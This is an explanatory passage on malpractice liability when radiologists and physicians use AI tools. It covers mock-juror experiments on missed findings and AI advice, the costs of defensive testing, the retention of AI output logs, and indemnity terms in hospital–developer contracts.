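In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public considered two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, which differed in what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rates. Brown University gives these figures for the brain case:

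| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% |
| The AI found no bleeding either | 50% |
| The AI found no bleeding, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

In a study led by Michael Bernstein, participants were much more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a finding if an AI had caught it than if the radiologist had no AI. When the AI had missed it too, this helped the radiologist only a little unless participants also learned that the AI makes mistakes. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as something magical that gets everything right.

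If a radiologist is sued for dismissing an alarm, the share of the tool's alarms that are false is useful to her defense. For the pneumothorax tool, nearly three in four were false. A jury that hears "the computer found it and she ignored it" may think differently once it learns this. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to calculate the figure for their own patients.

A follow-up in *Nature Health* varied how the radiologist used the AI. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged and the radiologist had missed. In one version she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan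 once, and 53% when she read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first study, though the two studies had different participants and asked slightly different questions.

Triage software complicates the two-reading arrangement because it moves flagged films to the top of the list, so the radiologist knows about the flag before she opens the film. To get an unaided first reading, the department would have to conceal which films had moved up, for instance by mixing in some unflagged ones. It would also have to record the first reading to prove that it happened. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help in court when the AI has missed the finding as well.

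Studies of treatment advice found a related pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed 2,000 US adults a case in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German participants, including the kind of physicians German courts might appoint as experts. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer or a different one. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether other careful physicians could have made the same decision.

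| AI's advice and physician's decision | Dose given | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

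(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Tacconelli and colleagues compare accepting AI advice with rejecting it. All three groups rated accepting advice to give the standard dose as more reasonable than rejecting it, but gave the two decisions similar ratings when the advice was non-standard. Comparing cases where the physician gave the same dose shows the AI's effect more directly. When the physician gave the non-standard dose, AI advice to do so raised the rating by 0.42 points among US adults and by 0.76 among German physicians. Among German adults, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

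These results weaken the older worry that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unusual AI advice, but they don't show that following it is safe. Every average was above the middle of the scale, and participants were rating reasonableness, not reaching a verdict. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of the US participants, mostly under preset rules about incomplete surveys and failed attention checks.

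A more serious limitation of all these studies is that participants judged one patient who they knew had been harmed. In the earlier example, the radiologist rejected 441 false alarms and wrongly rejected 9 correct ones. Only those 9 patients could sue her for ignoring an alarm, so each jury would see a case in which the computer was right, and none would see the cases of the 441 people who avoided an unnecessary test.

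A radiologist who wanted to be safe from such claims could order a CT scan whenever she disagreed with an alarm. That would mean 450 scans to find nine missed cases, or 49 needless scans for each case found. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, warns that this kind of caution exposes patients to anxiety and follow-up tests. A department might still decide that 49 needless scans are worth it for large collapses. It should make that decision openly, as it does with the threshold, rather than leave each radiologist to make it out of fear of a lawsuit.

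The experiments also give hospitals a reason to consider which AI outputs they keep. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images, where a patient's lawyer can find an alarm that the report never mentions. The ACR recommends against permanent storage unless a qualified end-user has incorporated the output into the report, but it also wants practices to log every acceptance and override. If a hospital deleted these logs to avoid lawsuits, it could not use them to detect drift in the AI's performance. A short reason in the override record, such as "skin fold, lung markings continue beyond the line", is better protection because it shows that the radiologist looked at the finding.

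### Developers who accept liability, and contracts that pass it back

When no specialist reviews an output, the developer can't argue that one should have caught the error. The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability for its product by contract, and American Medical Association policy is that developers of autonomous AI should do the same and carry suitable insurance. The same policy would put liability on whoever requires the use of an AI system, if the requirement prevents others from reducing the risk.

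A developer can often bear this risk better than a clinician can, because it can spread the cost over every test. If one test in 100,000 led to a payment of $344,000, the average in radiology, the cost would be $3.44 per test. The developer also has a reason to reduce its error rate, since it keeps the savings. However, a developer's promise to accept liability covers only the tool's intended use. A company that accepts liability for missed diabetic retinopathy has not accepted it for a missed tumour in the same eye, or for a clinic's failure to act on a referral.

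*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* would generalise the idea by making liability depend on how far the tool operates without *meaningful* human review. A developer could then no longer escape liability by requiring a clinician's signature. But whether review is meaningful depends largely on the hospital's staffing, so the developer might be liable because a hospital gave its radiologists ten seconds per film. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, suggests in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) that regulators and hospitals take a simpler first step by giving reviewing clinicians clear and limited roles. In the longer run, he wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work without constant oversight.

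For assistive tools, the contract often runs the other way. *From Algorithm to Bedside* observes that manufacturers often disclaim the legal exposure that clinicians carry, though it doesn't count how often. The key term is the indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A developer can weaken its indemnity in several ways:

- A cap may limit payment to the fees for the past year. If the hospital pays $40,000 a year and owes a patient $344,000, it bears $304,000 itself.
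- An exclusion may cover any use outside the instructions, including a threshold that the hospital changed.
- A reverse indemnity may make the hospital cover claims that patients bring against the developer.
- A review clause may make the indemnity void if a clinician did not verify the output.

The review clause needs the most careful reading. When a harmful output reaches a patient, a clinician has nearly always approved it or failed to check it. If the developer can treat each such case as a failure of verification, it will almost never have to pay under the indemnity.

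A contract between a hospital and a developer does not bind the patient, who can still sue either of them. Under the new EU directive, the developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. In practice, the contract's indemnity clause determines who ultimately pays and therefore who has a financial reason to prevent the error.

The hospital can negotiate contract terms that divide liability according to the table of causes. The developer would cover harm from its labels and from updates it released without notice, and would have to hand over version records after an incident. The hospital would cover harm from untested scanners and inadequate staffing. The hospital's lawyers can draft these terms, but they need a radiologist to tell them which failures a careful reader could have caught.
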